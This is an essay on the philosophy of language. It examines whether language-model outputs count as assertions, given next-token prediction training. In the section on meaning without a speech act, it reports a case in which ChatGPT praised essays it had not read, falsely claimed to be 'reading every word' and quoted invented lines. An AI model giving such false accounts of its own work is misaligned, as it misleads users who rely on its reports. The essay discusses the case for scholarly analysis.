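# The next-token prediction argument that language model outputs are not speech acts

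## Speech acts, assertion and how a language model produces text

The next-token prediction argument starts from how developers train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They first train a model on a single task, which is to assign high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next, given the beginning of a text. Some writers infer from this that a chatbot's output is only text. On this view, when a chatbot produces the words "The museum closes at five", nobody has claimed that the museum closes at five, or at least the model has not. Other writers reject the inference, but they need not hold that models do claim things, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

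To judge the argument, a reader needs some philosophy of language, which distinguishes claiming something from merely producing the words, and some machine learning, which explains the facts about training that the argument starts from.

### Content and force

A speech act is something a person does in saying something, such as asserting, asking, promising or warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes it from an act of speech, which is any uttering of meaningful words. Its example is a man who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in his sleep. He performs an act of speech but makes no promise, although his sentence is grammatical and contains the word "promise".

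The sleeper's words lack force. Philosophers divide an utterance into its content, roughly what the sentence says, and its force, which makes the utterance the speech act it is. "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" share the content that the door is shut. A speaker would normally use the first sentence to assert it, the second to ask about it and the third to command someone to make it true. Neither content nor force determines the other. "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat, and someone who learns only that Maria made a promise does not know what she promised.

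The cases that matter most here are plain declarative sentences uttered with no assertoric force, meaning that nobody asserts them. A woman at the window who says "It's raining" to a friend who is about to go out asserts that it is raining. If the friend later reports, "She said, 'It's raining'", he asserts something about her and nothing about the weather. An actor who speaks the line on stage does not assert that it is raining, and neither does a sound engineer in a windowless room who uses the sentence to test a microphone. If it happens to be raining outside, the engineer has uttered a true sentence with its ordinary meaning but has still asserted nothing.

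Part of an ordinary, serious remark can also go unasserted. The German logician Gottlob Frege pointed this out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives an example: "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." Someone who says this asserts the whole conditional but leaves open whether it is raining, even though the words "it is raining" have their usual content.

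*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) adds a more extreme case, in which ants crawling over sand happen to trace the sentence "N'djamena is the capital of Chad". Unlike the engineer, who chose some of the words, the ants chose none. This is a clear case of text production, which means the output of word strings without any speech act by whatever produces them. According to the next-token prediction argument, language models also only produce text in this sense.

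Frege put an assertion sign into his logical notation to show that the writer acknowledges a content as true. The American philosopher Donald Davidson objected that no such sign could guarantee an assertion in ordinary language, because every joker, storyteller and actor would at once use it to make a performance more convincing. R. M. Hare replied that a society could adopt a convention under which uttering a certain expression counted as performing the act, even on a stage. That may work for some speech acts, but it is harder to believe for assertion if asserting requires an intention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, since no convention can give a speaker an intention. Davidson's point still holds for the languages people actually use, so the words a chatbot produces, even "I assert that", cannot by themselves show whether anyone has asserted anything.

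### Austin's distinctions

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *How To Do Things with Words*, in which the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three things a speaker does with one utterance.

The first is the locutionary act, the act of saying something in the full normal sense. Austin divided it into three layers. The speaker makes certain noises, the noises are words of some language in some grammatical order, and the speaker uses the words with a more or less definite sense and reference. The earlier layers can occur without the later ones. A monkey may make a noise that sounds exactly like "go" without uttering the word. A pupil may read a Latin sentence aloud without knowing what it means, and so utter words without using them to mean anything.

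The second is the illocutionary act, or speech act proper, which a speaker performs *in* saying something. In Austin's example, someone who hears "It is going to charge" may know exactly what the words mean and which animal they refer to, but not whether the speaker is giving a warning or just describing the scene.

The third, the perlocutionary act, is what a speaker brings about *by* saying something. In Austin's example, one man says "Shoot her!" to another. In saying it, he urges or orders the other man to shoot, and he may also persuade him to. Austin offered a rough test for telling an illocution from its effects. Saying "I warn you that" can be enough to warn someone, but saying "I convince you that" is never enough to convince them.

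Because a speech act is distinct from its effects, a chatbot's outputs are not assertions merely because they change what readers believe. A passer-by who overhears the sound engineer may go back for an umbrella, even though the engineer has asserted nothing about the weather.

Austin also sorted the ways a speech act can go wrong. In a misfire, the act is not performed. A stranger who smashes a bottle on a ship and announces its name has not named it, because nobody gave him the authority. In an abuse, the act is performed but falls short of a standard. A man who says "I promise" with no intention of keeping his word has promised, but insincerely. Similarly, a liar does make an assertion, which is why others can hold it against him. A speaker can therefore assert something without believing it.

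It is less clear whether a speech act also needs a hearer who understands it. Austin thought that it generally does, which is plausible for warning or telling but doubtful for assertion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill says that the station is closed without noticing that Lisa has left the room. He hasn't told Lisa anything, but he does seem to have asserted that the station is closed.

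Austin set aside words spoken on a stage, in a poem or in soliloquy as uses "parasitic" on the normal one, so his lectures give a good vocabulary for ordinary talk but much less help with unusual sources of sentences. The everyday verb "say" is neutral about force. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts*, "She said that she would be more punctual in the future" leaves open whether she was predicting, promising or practising lines from a play. People can therefore report that "the chatbot said that the museum closes at five" without taking a side on whether it performed a speech act.

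### Assertion

Assertion is the speech act of presenting a content as true. Stating, claiming and affirming are near synonyms. Williams and Bayne call assertion arguably the central speech act. It is also the natural test case for chatbots, because so many people ask them factual questions. If chatbots cannot assert, it is hard to see how they could be conversation partners at all.

The phrase "putting forward as true" identifies assertion well enough but does not explain it. In a weak sense, someone who guesses that it will rain also puts a content forward as true, and so does an obsolete label on a bottle. Ordinary practice separates assertion from these weaker acts. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to an assertion but not to a conjecture. One may still ask for some reason for a conjecture, while a person who merely guesses need not give one.

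Philosophers give three broad kinds of answer to the question of what gives an utterance this force. Some say it comes from the speaker's mind, either from the belief the speaker expresses or from the effect the speaker intends to have on a hearer. Others say it comes from the function of utterances of that kind, such as giving hearers true beliefs. A third group says it comes from rules or commitments, because the utterance is subject to a rule such as "assert only what you know" or makes the speaker answerable for its truth.

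### Tokens, probabilities and the training objective

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its input is a sequence of tokens. Its output, strictly speaking, is a probability distribution rather than a word, and it gives every token in the vocabulary some probability of coming next. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) illustrates this with a page of a Harry Potter novel that breaks off mid-sentence, where the hero does not know "how to". The distribution might give 20% to "destroy", 7% to "find" and 0.003% to "sandwich".

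A model that assigns probabilities to the next token can also assign a probability to a whole text. The probability of the text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Long before chatbots, engineers built such models by counting how often words followed one another in a collection of texts. Counting soon becomes impractical as the sequences get longer. Schüle (2024) notes in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that a table for ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 could need up to 10⁵⁰ entries, so the counting models typically looked back only about three words. A neural network replaces the table with a function that has adjustable numbers, called weights. This function also gives distributions for sequences that never occurred in the training data.

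Training needs a measure of how well the weights are doing, and the training objective is the quantity that training adjusts them to improve. For next-token prediction it is the cross-entropy loss, which training makes as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(next token | preceding tokens)

The sum runs over every position in every training text. At each position, the training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

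Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The museum closes at five". After "The museum closes", the model assigns probability 0.9 to the correct next token, "at", for a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats. After "The museum closes at", it assigns 0.5 to "five", for a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats. The two losses add up to 0.798 nats, which is also −ln(0.9 × 0.5), so adding the losses is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the model had assigned "five" a probability of only 0.01, the loss on that token would have been 4.605 nats. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce these losses across the whole collection of texts.

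"Right" here means only "what the text contains". If the text says the museum closes at five but it really closes at six, the model still lowers its loss by raising the probability of "five". Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that next-token prediction can pass on to a model whatever information about answers to questions the training texts carry, but nothing in the objective itself ensures that the model's answers are correct.

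The objective does not favour a model that always backs the likeliest token, either. Averaged over the training data, the loss splits into two parts:

average loss = H(data) + D(data ‖ model)

H, the entropy of the data, measures how unpredictable the texts are, and changing the weights cannot reduce it. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution departs from that of the data, and it is zero only when the two match. If nine in ten training texts continue "The museum closes at" with "five" and one in ten with "six", a model that gives these tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.325 nats, the lowest possible. A model that gives them 0.5 each has an average loss of 0.693 nats. The ideal model for this objective reproduces the frequencies with which people's texts continue, as closely as the network can represent them.

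### Generating text

During this training the model writes nothing. The training program scores it on texts that already exist. Generation is a separate procedure, which runs after training with the weights fixed:

1. Feed in the tokens so far, beginning with the user's prompt, and compute the distribution over the next token.
2. Pick one token from that distribution.
3. Append it to the sequence.
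4. Repeat, until the token picked is a special one that marks the end.

The second step can be done in different ways. A program may always take the most likely token, which according to Kontorovich tends to give rather stilted prose, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Suppose the distribution after "The museum closes at" is 0.6 for "five", 0.3 for "six" and 0.1 for "noon". At temperature 1 the program draws in these proportions. At temperature 0.5 it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so it picks "five" more often. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together.

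Each appended token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so one early draw can change the rest of the text. The same model with the same prompt may produce "The museum closes at five" on one run and "The museum closes at six" on the next. By a language model's output, people usually mean the finished string, which the network and the picking procedure produce together.

### Base models and assistant models

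A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. It continues whatever text it receives. After "What is the capital of France?" it may well produce "Paris", but it may also produce more quiz questions, because many texts that contain such a question continue that way.

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant model, which answers users, follows instructions or completes tasks. Developers use example conversations, human ratings of the model's answers, and automatic checks of results, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. When they train on example conversations, they commonly keep the loss given above and change only the texts. Training with ratings and checks rewards whole answers, so the objective is no longer next-token prediction, but the generation loop stays the same. Schüle holds that post-training mainly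 steers the output and leaves the model's core handling of meaning largely unchanged, but acknowledges that others disagree. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found a measurable difference between base and post-trained models in a study of sixteen openly available models. As a base model works through a problem step by step, its distribution over possible answers may narrow without the right answer reliably gaining probability. After post-training, the narrowing generally does favour the right answer, though less so on problems too hard for the model. This result concerns accuracy, and a sentence can be accurate without being an assertion, as the microphone test showed.

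The loss formula has no term for a speaker, a hearer or illocutionary force. The generation loop runs the same way whether it produces an answer about a museum's opening hours or a line for a character in a play. Do these facts settle whether anyone, or anything, asserts that the museum closes at five?

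## The argument written out, and what it denies

The writings people cite for the next-token prediction argument are mostly about meaning, understanding or belief. A reader has to add a step to conclude from them that a chatbot asserts nothing, and the step differs by author.

### Where the argument comes from

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. As Mallory (2023) notes in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, they define linguistic meaning in terms of communicative intention, which is a speaker's intention to affect a hearer by having the hearer recognise that intention. The woman at the window who says "It's raining" wants her friend to believe that it is raining, and to believe it partly because the friend recognises that she intends this.

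A year later Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that text from a language model is "not grounded in communicative intent", or in any model of the world or of the reader's mind. They argued that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine can't do so. On this view, readers who find meaning in the text are under an illusion that comes from their own understanding of language. Bender stands by the passage. A May 2026 post, also called *Stochastic Parrots*, quotes it to correct how people have since interpreted the phrase.

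Both papers argue from what is missing from the training data. Neither argument depends on next-token prediction, so both would apply equally to a model trained to fill gaps in the middle of sentences.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives an argument that does depend on prediction. Suppose someone prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan says that, in an important sense, the person is really asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given how words are distributed in the vast public body of English text, and not who first walked on the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to the question about likely words.

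Shanahan adds two more prompts. The model continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". To a human reader, Armstrong's walk on the Moon is a fact about the physical world, Frodo's return is a fact about an imaginary world, and "little star" is only a fact about the wording of a nursery rhyme. Shanahan says these distinctions don't appear at the level of what the model itself does, which in all three cases is to generate likely words.

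Shanahan uses the examples to urge care with words such as "knows" and "believes", but they also bear on force. A person who supplied the three endings might be stating a fact with one, reporting what happens in a novel with another and reciting a rhyme with the third. The description "it generated likely words" fits all three, though another description of the same system might distinguish them.

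Shanahan comes closest to discussing speech acts when he compares a man called Bob with BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Alice asks both which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob understands that Alice is asking and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he replies to inform her. According to Shanahan, BOT has no such communicative intent, since it does not know in any meaningful sense that a person is asking or will read the answer. It answers because its developers have put a hidden passage before Alice's question that presents the text as a conversation with a clever and knowledgeable AI agent, and the model continues that text.

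Shanahan argues that the bare model, meaning the trained network without the program that manages the conversation, has no real knowledge, since "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Even if the model in some sense knows that "Burundi" is a likely next word, that is different from knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan compares this to knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", which is not knowing *that twinkle twinkle little*, because there is no such thing to know. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether BOT as a whole has beliefs, but he answers no, because it cannot use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do.

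Shanahan thinks post-training changes little here. Suppose half the public reveres a politician named Boris Frump and the other half reviles him. A base model prompted with "Boris Frump is a" may continue with a compliment or a crude insult. After training on human ratings, it may continue with "a well-known politician". The model still produces likely words, but now favors those that users and raters would most approve of. Shanahan even imagines an astronomical number of raters training a model that starts out producing random strings until it reaches the same abilities, without using next-token prediction at all. He says the final product matters most, so his premise is about what a model does when it runs, more than how it was trained.

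Many readers took Shanahan's 2022 paper to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects this reading and regrets the sentences that invited it. He had written that many tasks demanding intelligence in humans can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and he would now write "cast as". He says he was never making a claim about the ultimate nature of these systems. "LLMs do not literally have beliefs" is his shorthand for saying that "belief" is not always the appropriate word for a model, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. The word fits a simple chatbot poorly because the chatbot cannot, for example, go and check whether a nearby pot is full. He thinks the word fits better as systems gain images, tools and bodies, even though they may still have a token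 predictor at their core.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A language model produces a sentence by picking tokens that are likely to come next, as its training on next-token prediction equipped it to do.
2. Whatever produces a sentence in this way performs no speech act in producing it.
3. Therefore, a language model performs no speech act in producing a sentence. In particular, it asserts nothing.

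People who use the argument tend to leave out the second premise, but the argument needs it to connect the first premise, which is about tokens and likelihood, to the conclusion, which is about speech acts. The second premise needs a defence even though the training objective contains nothing about asserting, because the objective is a poor guide to what a trained model can do. It contains nothing about spelling or French grammar either, yet models trained on enough French text spell and inflect correctly.

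The second premise is also very general, because it covers every sentence that any such model produces. Examples of mere text production do not establish it. A model that continues a scene from a play may well assert nothing, but this shows only that something can pick likely tokens without asserting. The premise rules out doing both at once, so a single assertion made by picking likely tokens would refute it.

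The conclusion is only about the model. A person might still assert something *by means of* the model, as a bank tells its customers things through automatically generated letters. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite philosophers who defend the idea that older text-generating programs speak as proxies for the people who design and deploy them. Those designers worked out in advance which information each sentence would convey, but nobody does this for a chatbot. When ChatGPT refers to a user's essays as "those pieces", no designer has decided that the phrase is needed or what it should refer to. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the meaning of chatbot output does not derive transparently from designers' intentions. However, a company might still be answerable for what its chatbot tells customers, so getting from "the model asserts nothing"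 to "nobody asserts anything" requires a separate premise about the people involved.

### Superfluous or excluded

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of debunking argument, which helps explain why someone might accept the second premise. Debunking arguments appeal to the causal history of some behaviour to remove the reason for reading a mental state into it. Some aim to show that the mental state is *superfluous*, because the history explains the behaviour without it. Others aim to show that the history *excludes* the mental state.

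Losing a reason to believe a claim is different from learning that the claim is false. A teacher who learns that a student copied a correct proof no longer has a reason to think the student understands it, though the student still might. If the teacher learns instead that the page came out of a photocopier, the teacher can conclude that what produced it doesn't understand the proof, because photocopiers understand nothing.

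Grzankowski and colleagues also separate arguments that appeal to how a model was trained from arguments that appeal to how it works when it runs. The two distinctions together give four kinds. Their own examples concern consciousness, understanding, belief and pain, but each kind has a counterpart for assertion:

| | Assertion is superfluous | Assertion is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Appeal to training** | The model learned to predict texts full of sentences about opening hours. That explains why it produces one, and nobody needs to suppose that it asserts anything. | Only a history of talking with other speakers makes something able to assert. The model's history consists of predicting text. |
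| **Appeal to operation** | The model picked "five" because it was a likely token. That explains the sentence, and nobody needs to suppose that it asserts anything. | Asserting requires something that a process of picking likely tokens cannot have, such as an intention to inform. |

The superfluity version has the weaker conclusion. Even if it succeeds, it only removes a reason for thinking that the model asserts. To conclude that the model does *not* assert, one needs a principle of parsimony, such as that one should not suppose more than the evidence requires. The superfluity version also fails if the two explanations do not compete.

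Applying it to assertion raises a further difficulty. The targets of Grzankowski and colleagues are mental states. In their example for belief, the behaviour to be explained is "apparent cases of LLM assertion", and prediction makes belief superfluous as an explanation. A belief can cause someone's words, but an assertion is something the speaker does in producing the words, not a cause of them. Similarly, a complete account of how a chess program selected its move does not make it superfluous to add that the move was checkmate. If asserting requires a belief or an intention, prediction might still undercut the assertion indirectly, by making these superfluous. If asserting only requires that certain rules apply to the utterance, it is hard to see what prediction would make superfluous.

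The exclusion version has the stronger conclusion and is harder to establish. Its defender has to name something that asserting requires and show that no next-token predictor has it. Grzankowski and colleagues classify the claim of Bender, Gebru and colleagues as an exclusion claim. On their reconstruction, training a system to predict words and immersing it in a community of speakers can both lead to coherent text, but only immersion leads to understanding. This supports a conclusion about assertion only if asserting requires understanding, or the communicative intent that comes with it. Bender and Koller's claim is also an exclusion claim, about meaning rather than understanding. Extending it to assertion would take the added premise that nothing can assert with a sentence whose meaning it has not learned, much as Austin's pupil asserts nothing when reading Latin aloud.

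Shanahan's 2022 phrase "all it does" suggests that talk of knowledge is unnecessary once we have described the model as predicting text. Most of his reasons, however, support a different claim, that the model cannot have knowledge. He argues that the bare model has no access to anything outside the text against which its words could be checked, so its mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to truth.

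The fact of prediction contributes little to the argument by itself. Shanahan says that prompting a model with "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore" is really asking which words are likely to follow, and he says the same about the Moon prompt. Yet he finds it harder to settle whether these systems reason than whether they have beliefs, because the validity of an inference does not depend on contact with the world. The models predict tokens in both cases, so it must be their lack of contact with the world that makes belief easier to deny. Shanahan's argument is also about belief, so extending it to assertion would require a further premise connecting the two. That premise needs some care, because a liar asserts without believing.

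Stone and Stojnić give a more detailed route from a training objective to a missing communicative intention. It runs through post-training, in which developers commonly build a reward model, a program that scores possible replies by how well human raters would like them. The argument has three steps:

- An assertion that P is supposed to come from an aim of expressing P. A reward model scores particular texts in particular conversations, and nothing guarantees that it consistently favours texts that express P. Suppose a user asks whether the museum closes at five or at six, and adds that she thinks it is five. A system that has merely come to favour the word "yes" might reply "Yes, at five" if the answer is five and "Yes, at six" if the answer is six.
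- Philosophers commonly hold that an intention commits an agent, so that the agent stops considering options that conflict with it. A system that simply looks for the highest-scoring reply need not be committed to any outcome.
- A communicative intention is about a particular hearer, and it is supposed to work by the hearer's recognising it. The scores reflect what paid raters preferred on the whole. Stone and Stojnić ask what it would even mean to build the hearer's recognition into such a score.

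They conclude cautiously that chatbots "may well lack" the desires and intentions in question. The caution is appropriate, because the first two steps show only that the objective does not guarantee an intention. A trained model might still have acquired something like one as a means to high scores, and we would have to examine the model, not just its objective, to find out. Still, the exclusion version needs this kind of reasoning to explain what is missing and why. To complete the argument, one would also have to show that assertion requires communicative intentions.

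### Not language, not meaningful or not a speech act

Someone who calls a chatbot's output "only text" may be denying that it is language, that it has literal meaning, or that the model performs any speech act in producing it.

The philosopher Stefano Predelli denies that language model output is language. According to Mallory, Predelli holds that linguistic activity requires an agent with intentions, so artificially generated text contains no words. The string "Paris" on a screen would only resemble the word "Paris", as the noise of Austin's monkey resembles the word "go". Mallory points out that this depends partly on what "word" means. The screen certainly contains words if words are shapes, which might also appear in a cloud, but not if a word is a unit of communication that somebody produced intentionally. But Mallory also thinks that much of what people do with chatbots would be unintelligible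 if the outputs were in no way linguistic.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language model outputs have literal meaning. They argue that certain intentions are necessary for words to have a literal meaning on an occasion of use, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely largely on ambiguity to support the first premise. In one of their cases, Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though another available reading would have made her sentence true.

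They then extend the point to pronouns, to words like "tall", whose meaning depends on a comparison class, and finally to all words. In "There is something in the boot", "boot" usually means a piece of footwear in Canada but may mean part of a car in Britain, and the speaker's intention has to determine which variety of English is in use. They support the second premise by arguing that a model trained purely on text has no information about the things that words refer to, and so cannot form an intention to refer to them.

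Hattiangadi and Schoubye, unlike Shanahan, draw the conclusion about assertion themselves. Their example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman might be wearing the glasses, and the glasses might belong to either. If a model with no relevant intentions produced these sentences, there would be no fact about which of the possible contents it had expressed, so it "wouldn't have asserted anything". They argue that models lack the relevant intentions because of how they are trained, that their outputs therefore lack meaning, and that models therefore don't assert anything. Anyone who rejects the link between intention and literal meaning can resist this argument without deciding whether models assert.

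The conclusion of the numbered argument above, by contrast, is that the model performs no speech act. This is the weakest of the denials because the others imply it. If the output is not language, it has no literal meaning, and if it has no literal meaning, the model cannot use that meaning to assert anything. But a sentence can have literal meaning without being used to assert anything, as in the sound engineer's microphone test.

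### Meaning without a speech act

A chatbot's words could be in the same position as the engineer's. Stone and Stojnić argue that the chatbot's words are meaningful, and they deliberately leave open whether it performs a speech act. They begin with a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised pieces it had not retrieved, and when she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." It also quoted lines she had never written. Critics rightly call these outputs false, and a string of characters can be false only if it means something.

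According to Stone and Stojnić, three claims that look plausible separately cannot all be true:

- Chatbot output is meaningful.
- Output is meaningful only if whatever produces it has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose position Stone and Stojnić also discuss, reject the third and hold that ChatGPT makes assertions much as people do. Stone and Stojnić reject the second because of how people talk. A person who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may slip and say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The speaker never intended to use the word "rats", but the sentence is still false rather than meaningless, and in a quiz it would lose the speaker a point. Similarly, a doctor who means to remind a child of a school test may send "Don't forget the test at 4pm"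 to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

On their account, an output is a word because of the process that selects it. A speaker has said "racket" in the sense of a noise, rather than the thing tennis players use, if the process that produced the sound drew on the right entry in the speaker's mental vocabulary, and if that entry connects, through other speakers, to the word's origin. A wave that leaves the letters of "Spain" on a beach has no such vocabulary. They argue that a language model has something comparable, which it acquired through next-token prediction. During training, one use of "racket" helps to predict words like "tennis" and "serve" and the other helps to predict words like "din" and "banging", so the model comes to represent the two differently. On this view, training on next-token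 prediction is part of the reason the output consists of words, although it is supposed to make the output mere text.

Stone and Stojnić also disagree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about pronouns. They use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find this odd because they take "her" to be a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher would make better sense. It still sounds odd even if the speaker explains that "her" meant Thatcher. A rule of the language seems to link the object of the second clause to the object of the first, whatever the speaker intends.

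This is good evidence that intentions do not settle what every pronoun refers to, but it does not fully answer the example of the red glasses. On Stone and Stojnić's theory, an ambiguous passage has several underlying structures, each of which fixes what its pronouns refer to. Something still has to determine which structure a given output has. If the process that produced the output determines this, as it does with words, then whether the process inside a language model always settles on one structure is an empirical question. If it does not, some outputs may have no determinate content, but this would be a problem for particular sentences, not for chatbot output in general.

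None of this commits Stone and Stojnić to saying that chatbots assert anything. They warn against confusing whether an output is meaningful with whether the system itself has asserted, said or meant anything. Their "low bar" for meaning does not require mental states, rationality or the ability to communicate. A defender of the next-token prediction argument can therefore agree that ChatGPT's sentence about reading every word is meaningful English and false, and still deny that ChatGPT asserted it. An opponent who shows only that chatbot output is meaningful has given no reason to reject the conclusion that it is not a speech act.

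### Make-believe

Users might also only be pretending that a chatbot speaks to them. On Mallory's view, called fictionalism, chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful. They are props in a game of make-believe in which the chatbot speaks to its users. An actor can use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. The philosopher Kendall Walton, whose theory Mallory uses, describes cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears. A reader could enjoy the story while knowing that nobody wrote it.

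Make-believe of this kind can also teach people real facts. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot pretends for a moment that Italy is a boot, and learns where Crotone is. In the same way, a person who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" can learn the capital, though nobody has literally said anything. Mallory offers this make-believe account as an alternative to the view that users are deluded, but accepts that some are.

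Fictionalism can survive the failure of the next-token prediction argument. Mallory gathers three kinds of reason for thinking that chatbot output is meaningless: chatbots lack the right causal or social connections to the things words refer to, they lack communicative intentions, and they do not follow conventions. When discussing conventions, Mallory also reports the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that an agent can assert something sincerely only if it could have chosen to assert it insincerely, and that machines have no will with which to choose.

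Mallory points out that none of these arguments relies on the details of a machine's architecture. They apply to everything Mallory counts as a chatbot, including simple rule-based programs, many of which were never trained to predict anything. Showing that next-token prediction is compatible with assertion would therefore not undermine them, unless their defenders use prediction to explain why a chatbot has no intentions. Evidence that a chatbot has intentions or follows conventions would challenge them more directly, and Mallory accepts that future systems might do so.

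## In what sense a language model predicts the next token

The argument's first premise is that a language model picks tokens that are likely to come next, as its training equipped it to do. People usually shorten this to "it predicts the next token", which hardly anyone disputes. But the short version can mean at least four things:

- *Training objective.* Developers adjusted the weights so that the model would give high probability to the token that actually came next in a text.
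- *Form of the output.* Given some tokens, the network returns a probability for every token that could follow.
- *Process inside the network.* Between input and output, the network does nothing except estimate which words usually follow which.
- *What the running system does.* When a chatbot replies to someone, "it is predicting tokens" is a complete description of what it is doing.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues give separate mathematical definitions of the output and the training objective. Neither definition restricts how the network computes its probabilities or what people use them for.

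Suppose a visitor tells a chatbot that it is four o'clock and asks whether there is still time to see the museum. The chatbot replies, "The museum closes at five, so you have about an hour." Developers trained the network to predict text, and it returned a probability distribution before each word of this reply. We still don't know why "hour" got a high probability. Perhaps "you have about an hour" is a common phrase in texts about closing times, or the network subtracted four from five. We also don't know whether the system was answering the visitor, continuing a short story or translating a guard's remark from French. The probabilities before each word might be much the same in all three cases.

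In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's training objective that it only predicts tokens, and therefore that it cannot reason. They argue that this inference ignores post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. They accept that facts about an untrained model can settle some questions, since mathematicians can prove that certain network designs cannot carry out certain computations. A defender of the next-token prediction argument could look for a similar proof about assertion, but would have to say what asserting requires.

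The word "next" can also mislead, because a model trained to predict one token at a time can learn patterns that span much longer stretches of text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising the loss on single tokens can produce models whose longer passages are statistically indistinguishable from the training text to any test with limited computing power. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, add that networks come to represent grammatical structure and relations between words as they get better at prediction, although the training objective is not defined in terms of either. They say this does not require the model to "really" understand anything. It does not require the model to assert anything either, just as a perfect forgery of a signed contract is hard to tell from a real one although nobody has agreed to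 its terms.

### Forecasting and generating

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow has made a prediction in the ordinary sense. It will either rain or not, and over many days we can check how good the forecasts are.

Training a base model is like this, because the next token already exists. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the standard method, teacher forcing, in which the training program supplies the true preceding text at every position. Suppose the text is "The museum closes at five on Sundays" and the model strongly favours "six" after "at". Its loss goes up, but the text doesn't change, so the model still has "five" in front of it when it predicts the following word.

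When the model generates text, there is no true continuation for its output to match or fail to match. Suppose the network again gives 0.6 to "five", 0.3 to "six" and 0.1 to "noon", and the program draws "six". Then "six" is the next token because the program drew it. The program will draw "noon" one time in ten, so the system doesn't always output the token with the highest probability.

During training, a language model's guess was wrong if it didn't match the next token in the training text. When the model replies to a user as a chatbot, there is no existing text to compare the reply with. People judge a reply such as "The museum closes at six" by whether the museum does close at six, which is a standard that the training objective did not contain.

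One can still reasonably describe a base model's distribution as a forecast of how a text would continue if a person had written it. If someone feeds in an existing document, the forecast can again be right or wrong, because the text has an actual next token. But picking a token from the distribution is not another forecast, just as someone who estimates that 60% of the balls in a bag are red does not make a second estimate by pulling one out.

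During generation, a language model produces the text itself rather than commenting on a text that somebody else is producing. This matters because much of the argument's appeal comes from a contrast between predicting and doing. A commentator who predicts a goal has not scored one, and a system that predicts the words "The museum closes at five" may likewise seem not to have told anyone when the museum closes. But calling the output a prediction doesn't rule out that the system has told someone this. Producing an output isn't enough to show that it has, since drawing balls from a bag produces an output too, and that isn't telling.

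### Which system the argument is about

The "it" in "it predicts the next token" is also unclear. Shanahan ranks systems built on language models by how appropriate it is to speak of their beliefs, and the same ranking is useful for assertion.

The lowest level is the bare model, which only returns probabilities and does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system. Shanahan (2022) is willing to say that the model encodes knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia contains knowledge, and nobody literally thinks that an encyclopedia believes what is in it.

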